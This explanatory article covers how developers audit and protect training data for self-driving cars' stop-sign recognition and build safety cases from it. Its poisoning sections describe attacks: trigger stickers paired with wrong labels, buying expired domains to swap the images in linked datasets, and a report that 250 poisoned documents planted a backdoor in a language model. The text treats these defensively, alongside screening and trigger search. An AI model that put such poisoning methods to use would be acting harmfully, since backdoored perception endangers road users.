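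In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving cars. Its safety principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not mention training data. The government did not plan to start the full system until the second half of 2027.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which mentions training data or includes a test of whether a car recognises a stop sign. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. It can therefore act on a car that runs stop signs, but usually only after the car has done so on a public road.

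Guidance from outside the regulator goes further. Carlton and Eshete recommend that engineers describe the training data for traffic sign recognition and that companies regularly publish how they developed and evaluated the system. In their survey, 56.6% of respondents said seeing test data would make them more comfortable with the technology. The profile is voluntary, and its table of US requirements and standards lists only one federal rule, which covers protecting a vehicle's occupants.

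## Checking and protecting the data

An auditor needs a way to find bad labels before confirming that fewer than 1% of hand-held stop signs lack a correct one. Developers can check for wrong labels, missing variants, overlap between training and test images, and tampering. Each check compares the data with something else, such as a second opinion, a list of required conditions or an earlier copy, so it misses any fault that both share.

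### Second opinions from people

The simplest way to check a label is to show the sign to several people who cannot see one another's answers. If 8 of 11 choose "stop", the developer can store that share, 0.73, and send the sign to an expert because the vote was split.

Raw agreement is misleading when one class is rare. Imagine two annotators who each sort 1,000 signs into "stop" and "other". Both choose "stop" for 20 signs and "other" for 960, and each chooses "stop" for 10 signs that the other does not. They agree on 98% of the signs, but two people who picked "stop" at random for 3% of signs would agree on 94.2%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

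κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is about 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This lower figure is fairer because the annotators disagreed on half of the 40 signs that at least one of them called a stop sign.

Voting catches individual slips but not a mistake that everyone makes. If annotators follow instructions to label hand-held signs as "other", they can agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) and still get every one of those labels wrong. Annotators also can't vote on a sign that nobody has drawn a box around.

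In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked pedestrian labels in the KITTI dataset and concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. Collecting eleven answers to the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds per box, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of "yes" answers was still about 0.41 wide. Asking two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what it was doing, took 57 seconds and narrowed the interval to 0.29. Relabelling with the single question introduced several hundred new errors.

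Expert reviewers can catch faults in the labeling instructions because they know what the car needs the labels for. Having them check everything would cost too much, so they usually review a sample or the cases another check has flagged.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

A program can link the labels for each physical sign through a recording and flag gaps, jumps in box size and changes of class, since a real stop sign does not disappear for a tenth of a second and then return. This catches errors in a few images, but not a sign that the annotator missed throughout the recording. Kang and colleagues looked for objects that were labeled in some images of a recording but not in others, and found only one such object in their two driving datasets. Objects with no label at all were much more common.

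Comparing sensors can expose a sign that annotators missed in every image. If lidar shows a bright, flat plate beside the road and the camera image has no label there, a person still has to check whether the plate is a stop sign. The sensors' clocks also have to agree. At 50 km/h, a lidar reading taken a tenth of a second after the photograph places the sign 1.4 metres too close. Experts told Saeeda and colleagues that developers often lack the timestamp checks and calibration records that would reveal such errors.

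### Disagreement with a trained network

A trained network can act as another annotator by drawing its own boxes. A program compares them with the labels, and people review the differences. Penquitt and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which differences to review, using the real errors they had found in COCO, Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and KITTI. The ranges below cover the four datasets.

| Method | Share of real errors found | Share of flagged cases that were real errors |
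|---|---|---|
| Review every detection that matches no label | 98–100% | 0.4–2% |
| Rank those detections by the detector's confidence | 44–62% | 28–57% |
| Loss inspection, which flags labels that produce a high loss | 14–41% | 7–21% |
| ObjectLab, which scores how well labels and detections fit | 23–39% | 24–41% |
| MetaDetect, which uses a second model to judge each detection | 16–34% | 24–51% |

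Reviewing everything finds nearly all the errors, but people have to look at 50 to 250 cases for each error found. The other rows use the cut-off that best balances the two shares. Simple ranking by confidence found more errors than the three specialised methods on every dataset, although the comparison is not quite even because loss inspection used a different detector. Earlier studies reported good results for such methods on labels that researchers had deliberately damaged. Real errors seem to be harder to find, probably because so many involve small or half-hidden objects.

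Ranking cannot find an object that the detector never proposes. In the 2025 pedestrian study, 330 pedestrians had a missing or badly placed box. Even at the lowest confidence setting, one detector proposed boxes for 186 of them and another for 260. When Penquitt and colleagues also counted very small pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. The annotator and the detector could likewise both miss a stop sign of an unfamiliar design.

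*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a network that learns to recognise missing, wrong and invented labels, and reports 459 label errors in Cityscapes. That count does not show how many errors remained.

### How learned observation assertions rank suspect labels

A detector's confidence ignores whether an object behaves plausibly over time. Kang and colleagues' method, learned observation assertions, takes this into account. The developer names a few measurable features, such as an object's volume and speed, and the software learns from existing labels how common each value is. To find objects that annotators missed, it then works in four steps:

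1. It runs a detector over a lidar recording and links overlapping boxes into tracks, one for each object.
2. It discards every track that matches a human label, which leaves the objects that only the detector found.
3. It looks up how likely each remaining track's volumes and speeds are.
4. It averages the logarithms of those likelihoods and ranks the tracks, with the most plausible first.

Kang and colleagues give the example of an unlabelled truck that the detector found at two moments. Its estimated volumes were 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, and its speed was 2 metres per second. With likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the truck's score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17. A false detection that changed size abruptly might have likelihoods of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.01. It would score −2.84 and appear far down the list, so a reviewer would see the truck first.

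In the 15-second scene that the team had audited exhaustively, the ten highest-ranked tracks in each class included 18 of the 24 missing objects. The method also found the motorcycle that the first internal audit had missed. On the Lyft data, 69% of the top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 39% for a hand-written rule whose results the team sorted by confidence. On the internal data, the advantage was much smaller, at 76% against 71%.

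These rates come from scenes already known to contain errors, so reviewers would see more false alarms in cleaner data. The method also ignores tracks with only one or two detections, so it could miss a sign that appears briefly between parked vans. The team tested it on vehicles and people, not signs. A version for stop signs could use their standard sizes and the fact that most of them don't move, but the second would count against a sign held by a road worker.

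### Counting variants and searching for rare signs

A coverage check counts the images that match a list of required signs and conditions, and reports the gaps. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, dataset specifications often set a minimum number of distinct signs and list details such as how much of a sign is hidden, which lane it applies to, the weather and the country.

The count has to cover combinations of conditions, because a dataset with 300 hand-held signs at night and 300 in rain meets both of the earlier example requirements even if it has no hand-held signs on rainy nights. Six kinds of stop sign, four kinds of weather and three levels of light give 72 combinations. Counting will reveal any combination that has no examples, but it won't reveal variants that nobody listed or show whether the labels are right.

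To fill a gap, a developer can plan new drives or search its cars' existing recordings. A network that links text with images can look for "road worker holding a stop sign", for example. The fictional fleet in the previous section passes about 2,000 hand-held signs a week. A search that found 60% of them would yield 1,200 a week, more than enough to meet a numerical target. But the other 800 would probably include most of the tilted, distant and half-hidden signs, which the car is most likely to miss. Searching by something other than the sign, such as traffic cones or the dates and places on roadworks permits, should give a less biased sample.

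### Keeping test signs out of the training data

A near-duplicate search reduces each image to a short list of numbers that changes little when someone resizes or brightens the picture. It then compares every test image with the training images and reports very similar pairs, and the developer puts both images in the same set. This catches copies, neighbouring video frames and the altered versions that developers make to enlarge a dataset. It can miss two photographs of the same sign taken in summer and in snow, even though a network might still recognise the junction from the buildings.

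Splitting the data by location, with every image of a junction in the same set, closes that gap. The split should use the sign's position rather than the camera's, because if a sign is visible from 200 metres away, a test image taken 150 metres from the nearest training image can still show the same sign.

Computer-generated training pictures may closely copy a photograph in the test set, and separating the two sets by location does not prevent this. It also does not remove a labelling mistake that the same annotators made in both sets.

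### Hashes, signatures and records

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. A toy version adds up the positions of a label's letters in the alphabet, so "stop" gives 19 + 20 + 15 + 16 = 70. If someone changes the label to "yield", the sum falls to 55, which reveals the change. But "post" also adds up to 70, so the toy version would miss that substitution. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 binary digits, and changing one letter alters about half of them. An undetected substitution is practically impossible because nobody knows a workable way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

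For a large dataset, the developer calculates a hash for each image together with its label, and then one for the whole list of hashes. A program repeats the calculation before training. If one label has changed from "stop" to "speed limit", the overall hash no longer matches, and comparing the old and new lists shows which record changed. The check catches accidents, such as a faulty file conversion, as well as attacks.

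An intruder who can edit a label may also be able to replace the stored hash. A digital signature makes the replacement detectable. The person responsible for the data signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered data.

Other records and restrictions support these checks:

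- **Version control** keeps every earlier state of the dataset. If an error turns up, the team can restore the old labels and list the networks that learned from the bad ones.
- **Access control** limits who can change what. An annotator might be able to propose a label but not approve it. This makes tampering harder for one dishonest employee, but not for two who cooperate.
- **Provenance records** state where each image came from, who labelled it, under which instructions and with which tools. If one contractor has misunderstood a rule, the team can find all the other labels that the contractor made under it.

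None of these controls checks whether a label matches what was on the road. A signature proves only that the label has not changed since someone signed it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and its partners, similarly warns that hashes and signatures verify downloaded data against its source but do not cover changes made before publication.

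### What security agencies recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It lists ten practices. Those most relevant to labels are using reliable sources, tracking provenance, verifying hashes, signing every revision and controlling access. Several others, including encryption, privacy techniques and secure deletion, mainly keep data secret and do not correct wrong labels.

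Under the guidance, the person who makes a change should sign it, and the provenance record should be a ledger that people can add to but not edit. A cropped or resized image should become a new entry instead of replacing the original. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails they should stop the run and audit the data.

It also describes an attack on datasets that consist of web links. When the registration of a linked website expires, an attacker can buy the address and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. A hash published with each link would expose the replacement.

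Other parts of the advice are less suited to stop signs. The guidance suggests that a gradual fall in accuracy probably means the world has changed, while an abrupt fall suggests an attack. But a backdoor does not reduce accuracy until its trigger appears, and a state could cause an abrupt fall by introducing a new sign design. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Clean images do little to correct the association between a trigger and the wrong label, however, if the trigger appears only in the attacker's images. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. If image networks behave similarly, enlarging the dataset would offer little protection.

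The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the supply-chain guidance quoted above in October 2025 and expanded it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. The expanded version advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until it has passed tests, and to maintain an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. According to this version, prevention is often more effective than detection. NCSC-NZ also states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but its case study names no victims. Both documents address organisations in general, so a car maker still has to decide how many bad stop-sign labels it will accept.

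### Screening for poisoned images

Outlier detection looks for images that differ from others with the same label. A stop sign with a yellow sticky note and the label "speed limit" looks out of place among speed limit signs. It is also mislabelled, so a second annotator or an independent network may well catch it. The reviewer should then look for other images with the same mark, because correcting one label leaves the rest of the attack in place.

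Screening is harder when the attacker leaves every label correct, as in one version of Aiken and colleagues' attack on image generators, because only the mark is then unusual. A hypothetical filter might catch 90% of marked pictures and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In a dataset of 40,000 pictures with 170 marked ones, about the number in that experiment, it would flag 153 marked pictures and about 1,990 normal ones. Reviewers would find about one poisoned picture in every 14 they checked, and 17 would remain in the dataset. Deleting every flagged picture would avoid the review but create a new fault, because snow-covered and hand-held stop signs are also unusual and could be deleted too.

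Developers can also inspect the trained network for triggers. For each class, a program searches for the smallest mark that makes the network assign almost any sign to that class. If most classes need a mark covering a third of the sign, but "speed limit" needs one the size of a sticky note, the network may have a backdoor. This evidence is only suggestive, because an attacker can also compute a pattern that fools a network with no backdoor. Because the program looks for small marks, it may also miss triggers such as a faint pattern spread over the whole sign or an everyday object beside it.

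A third approach is to retrain the network on data that the developer trusts. In published experiments, how well this works has depended heavily on the attack. Retraining on recoloured images reversed most of the damage in Hapuarachchi and colleagues' experiment. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, but part of the backdoor remained.

Neither result shows how often screening would find a backdoor in a manufacturer's data. The NSA and its partners recommend outlier detection before every training run but give no detection rates. They call filtering large web datasets a "best-effort endeavor".

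The later guidance also suggests training several networks on different parts of the data and comparing their outputs. This won't expose a backdoor in ordinary tests, because the outputs match until the trigger appears. But it could protect a car that runs three such networks and follows the majority, if only one of them was trained on the poisoned images.

### Learning from errors on the road

All these checks take place before the car drives, and some faults will get past them. Developers therefore collect errors from cars in use, relabel the images, retrain the network and send the new version back to the fleet. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel. They report that Tesla's flywheel had taken in data from more than nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo uses a program called a critic to flag poor driving in more than 100 million driverless miles,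 and feeds those cases into a simulator for further training.

For example, a car with a supervising driver fails to detect a stop sign behind foliage, and the driver brakes. The mismatch between the driver's action and the software's output triggers an upload. Annotators label the sign, and engineers find similar recordings and use them to train the next network, without anyone having had to foresee the fault or write a requirement for it.

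The loop can repair only the errors that are detected. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake when the system misses a stop sign, so a miss on a quiet street may leave no signal. Some systems select images for which the network's output is uncertain, but when the network misses a sign completely, its output may show no uncertainty. When Kang and colleagues used learned observation assertions to look for a detector's mistakes, 82% of the top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 42% when they selected uncertain detections. Some of the mistakes had confidence scores as high as 95%. The comparison covered only five scenes.

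Bad data can also enter through the loop, for instance if the current network draws the first labels for new images and leaves out the signs it missed on the road. The loop is easier to attack than the huge volume of recordings suggests, because it selects cases that confused the car. If an attacker puts a confusing mark on a stop sign, the company is therefore more likely to select the image. A wrong automatic label could then begin to turn the mark into a trigger.

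A repair can also look better than it is. If engineers train the network on the junction where the car failed and then test it there, it may pass because it has memorised that junction. They need to test it on similar signs at junctions that were not in the training data. The 2025 guidance calls for verification and validation whenever new data enter the model, which for a busy fleet means repeating the checks with every release.

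The following table matches the main faults with the controls discussed here.

| Fault | Controls that can catch it | Controls that usually miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator overlooks or misnames a sign | Other annotators, disagreement with a network | Hashes and signatures |
| A box is missing or misplaced in a few images | Consistency over time | Coverage counts |
| All annotators follow a bad instruction | Expert review, comparison with lidar or a map | Agreement between annotators |
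| The network that drew the first labels misses a kind of sign | Fresh labelling of a sample by people, comparison with lidar or a map | Disagreement with the same network |
| A listed variant or combination is absent | Coverage counts | All label checks |
| Nobody thought to list a variant | Errors collected from the road | Coverage counts |
| One sign is in both training and test data | Split by location, near-duplicate search if the images look alike | All label checks |
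| Someone changes a label in storage | Hashes, signatures, provenance ledger | Coverage counts, if the change is small |
| A label was wrong before signing | All label checks, to varying degrees | Hashes and signatures |
| Poisoned images have a trigger and wrong labels | Label checks, outlier detection, trigger search | Tests on ordinary images |
| Poisoned images have a trigger and correct labels | Outlier detection if the mark is conspicuous, trigger search if it is small | Label checks |
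| A downloaded model contains a backdoor | Trigger search, sometimes retraining | All checks on the developer's own images |

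## What a safety argument built on data can show

A company that has audited its labels and signed its dataset still has to show that its cars will stop at stop signs. It needs an argument that connects the state of the data to the behaviour of the car.

### The case for assuring the data

Engineers usually write down what a program must do, and reviewers check the program against that specification. A trained network has no such document. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that representative data take its place. Reviewing the data is therefore the nearest equivalent to reviewing the design. For example, if the data label every road worker's stop sign as "other sign", a network that ignores those signs has done what its developers in effect specified.

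Data checks can also find faults that tests tend to miss, such as backdoors and labelling mistakes shared by the training and test images. A developer can look for both before any car drives. Because every car runs the same network, correcting 100 labels and retraining can fix such a mistake across the whole fleet.

Computer security traditionally aims to keep data confidential, available and intact. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), the security writers Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer argue that the last of these aims, integrity, matters most for AI. They compare an AI system to a scientific instrument, which is useless unless someone calibrates it against reality. In their account, errors can enter through the training data, the model, the conditions in which it runs or the handling of its output, and each level compounds the errors of the levels before it, so they want controls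 at every level.

They also write that autonomous vehicles with incorrect data have made fatal decisions, but name no case. Regulators have not traced any of the stopping failures described earlier to training data, so the argument is based on how these systems work rather than on crash records.

### Stickers and the word "integrity"

Schneier writes on his blog, Schneier on Security, that integrity is "your biggest security problem" for anyone building an AI system. He counts small stickers on road signs as an integrity violation because the model cannot distinguish legitimate input from malicious input. Another essay on the blog, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, recommends protecting input by authenticating its source, signing sensor data, and comparing several kinds of input.

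Signing camera images and auditing the training data do not protect against stickers on a stop sign. The camera is genuine, and its signed image accurately shows a sign with stickers on it. The attack also works on a network trained on flawless images. Only another kind of input, such as a map, could reveal the error.

The essay's list of integrity failures includes a rocket lost to a number too large for its format, an airliner's faulty sensor and an image generator that drew chief executives as white men. If "integrity" covers all of these, it means little more than "the computer got it wrong", and the claim that integrity is AI's main problem becomes almost true by definition. The broad sense is still a useful reminder that digitally signing a wrong label only preserves the mistake. But a safety argument needs narrower claims, such as "nobody has changed these labels since approval" or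 "fewer than 1% of hand-held signs lack a label". Each of these needs its own evidence, and neither would show that a car can read a stop sign with stickers on it.

### How a safety case connects data to the car

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case around a trained network. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages, each ending with a claim and the evidence for it. The 2025 article applies the method to road signs and considers, among other failures, a missed stop sign that lets a vehicle enter a junction at speed.

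The top claim is that the network meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the conditions for which the system is designed. Part of the support is a claim that the data are sufficient, which in turn depends on two others:

- **The data requirements are good enough.** A dataset that met them would make it possible to train a network that is safe enough. For hand-held stop signs, the developer might claim that images from 2,000 roadworks will do.
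- **The dataset meets the requirements.** It really does contain those 2,000 roadworks, correctly labelled.

Audits, coverage counts and hashes support the claim that the dataset meets its requirements. The claim that the requirements are good enough depends largely on expert review and statistical analysis. According to Hawkins and colleagues, it "is not possible to claim that the data alone can guarantee" that the network will meet its safety requirements. The later stages of AMLAS therefore cover training, independent testing and use in the complete system.

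Even the coverage claim is hard to support in full. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system has to recognise 43 classes of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That gives 16,856 combinations, or 392 for each class. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything. They ask developers to explain why the gaps don't matter, but set no limit on the number of gaps.

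AMLAS also assumes that the rest of the safety process gave the network the right requirements. If nobody thought to include hand-held stop signs in those requirements, every later claim could be true and the car could still miss them.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. They published the code, the data and the whole safety case, which has 34 parts.

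| AMLAS stage | What SMIRK's developers provided |
|---|---|
| Scope | A hazard workshop, which identified missed pedestrians and needless braking |
| Requirements | Numerical limits, such as missing pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres |
| Data | 20 data requirements and 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios |
| Training | A record of design choices and a test on 139,526 images |
| Verification | A test by a separate team on 208,884 images that the developers had not used |
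| Deployment | 38 scenarios with the complete system, 25 of them with pedestrians |

One data requirement allows the box around a pedestrian to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian. Another requires the data to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A table links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports, so a reader can trace how the boxes in the images relate to the car's braking.

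On its own, the network raised too many false alarms, so the developers added a filter, a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The separate team's results show that the filter also had drawbacks.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 50 m with a missed pedestrian | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
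| Five-image sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | 1% as written, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The filter cut false detections by more than 90% but increased misses at close range nearly 18-fold. The team accepted this because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has almost no chance to correct sudden needless braking. In a driverless car, nobody could make up for the extra misses, so the same tradeoff would be much harder to defend.

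Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement. Whether it met the one for five-image sequences depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, and the system had them in 2.3%.

The developers trained the network on three human figures, and the separate team tested it on three others: a businesswoman, a child and a road worker. The published counts imply that the road worker accounts for almost 90% of the misses within 50 metres once the filter is on. All three figures appear in the same scenarios, so the miss rate for the road worker was about 8%, above the 7% limit that the system met overall. Perhaps the filter treated unfamiliar work clothes as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and do not discuss this result. The complete system braked in all four of its scenarios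 with the road worker, but that is a small sample.

The system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car had barely slowed when it hit them. The system is mainly required to brake when a collision is imminent, so the safety case can hold even when the car hits someone.

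Borg and colleagues admit large gaps. SMIRK is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team excluded deliberate attacks, did not work out how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle, and warns against ever using SMIRK in one. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. For stop signs, the more important gap is that the simulator produced all the labels, so the safety case does not test whether auditing human labels makes a network safer.

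Other researchers have since extended SMIRK and AMLAS. *PCICF* (2025) adds groups of pedestrians to SMIRK's data, because a lone pedestrian is not representative of a city junction. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, which may have no fixed set of labelled images to audit. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving systems that combine vision, language and action in one model. Paterson and colleagues mainly consider conventional networks.

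### Why testing alone is not enough

A sceptic might skip the data and simply test the car. Suppose it misses a stop sign on a share *p* of approaches, and each approach is independent of the others. The chance of no misses in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a perfect result satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a car approaches stop signs *n* times without a miss, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore requires about three million approaches without a miss. Ten test cars that each make 200 approaches a day would take just over four years. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million approaches.

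A fleet that makes two million stop-sign approaches a week could finish the count in ten or eleven days, but it would expose the public to untested cars, and someone would have to notice every miss. The count also applies only to the network that made the approaches, so engineers have to start it again whenever they retrain the network. A company may argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but it needs other evidence to support that argument.

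Repeated approaches to the same signs provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If the cars pass the same 1,000 signs 3,000 times each, and the network's errors depend mostly on the sign, the effective sample size is closer to 1,000 than to three million. The result would then show only that the network fails on no more than about 0.3% of signs.

Records about the training data help a tester decide which approaches to add. In the earlier example, one approach in 1,000 is to a hand-held sign, so three million ordinary approaches would include about 3,000 of those. That is enough to support a miss rate below one in 1,000, but not the required one in 5,000. If the records show that the training data are also short of hand-held signs, the tester knows to add more approaches to those signs.

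### Why data evidence alone is not enough

No accepted formula converts a label-error rate into a crash rate. Such a formula would have to predict how a network responds to the errors, how its missed detections are distributed as the car approaches a sign, and what other traffic is doing at the time. The error rate alone is not enough to predict even the network's response, because concentrated errors do far more harm than scattered ones.

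Label quality can matter. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by resolving their differences rather than by majority vote. But nobody can convert that result into an error rate for stop signs. And if Waymo's account is right, even perfect sign labels would not have prevented the failure behind its school-bus recall.

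### Which evidence should carry the weight

Schneier and Ottenheimer emphasize data and process, as do Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm in their work on dataset safety. Evidence about data and process is available before the car drives, and it can help engineers find the cause of a fault. The weak point of the argument is the inference that a good dataset will produce a good network.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* quotes Hawkins, who helped to write AMLAS, on SACE, an eight-stage method that covers the whole system and its surroundings, not only the network. The AMLAS safety case becomes one part of this larger argument. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also favour a holistic framework in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They identify gaps that developers must close before the assurance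 of AI-based systems is comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems.

Assuring the whole vehicle can reduce the testing needed. If the camera system and the map each miss one stop sign in 1,000, independently, a car that stops when either reports a sign misses one in a million. Testers could support each 1-in-1,000 rate with only 3,000 trials without a miss. But this saving depends entirely on the two missing signs independently, and testers would again need three million approaches to confirm the combined rate directly.

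Others would judge the car by its crash record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. In the first, which covers 7.1 million miles with no human driver, the cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury than human drivers, and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, the type that a missed stop sign would be expected to cause.

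Insurance records support this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population as a whole. Compared with newer cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Differences this large would be hard to explain if Waymo's cars often ran stop signs at speed. But Waymo's researchers produced the crash comparisons, and two of them, Gode and Victor, also co-wrote the first insurance study. The human benchmark also has to be corrected for unreported crashes and for differences in roads and vehicles, and the result depends partly on how that is done. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids some of these problems by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. It needs no mileage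 figures and covers every company that files crash reports with NHTSA. Its results for intersections point in the same direction, but the method cannot show whether automated cars crash less often overall.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are safer than other cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive between 214 and 273 million miles to show that its rate is lower. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, but those miles were spread across many versions of its software.

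A good average crash rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a fleet drives 56.7 million miles and passes one stop sign per mile, and one in every thousand of those signs is hand-held. If the fleet misses 1% of the hand-held signs, 50 times the limit in the earlier example, and one in 100 of those misses ends in a crash, the fault causes about six crashes. At the national average in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, human drivers would have about 119 police-reported crashes over that distance. A fleet with 55% fewer would have 54. Six more would bring the total to 60, still about half the human number, even though the cars would be dangerous to road workers.

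### What could settle the disagreement

The dispute over data is about whether label errors have predictable effects. Researchers could test this by training many networks on the same images, with the labels removed from a growing share of hand-held signs, and measuring how often each network misses such a sign throughout the car's approach. If the results were similar across networks and cities, a limit on label errors could replace some road testing. If they varied widely, an audit of the data could still find faults but would provide little evidence of how often the car fails.

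The whole-vehicle approach leaves open how often the safeguards fail together. A company could take a sample of stop signs surveyed by people, find the share of approaches on which the camera system and the map both missed the sign, and compare that share with the product of their separate miss rates.

Anyone who argues that a fleet is safe from its past record needs to show that the record applies to the next software release and to rare signs. That would require the number of violations and approaches for each software version and type of sign. Waymo publishes its total mileage, but this doesn't show how many times its cars encountered a school bus or a road worker's sign.
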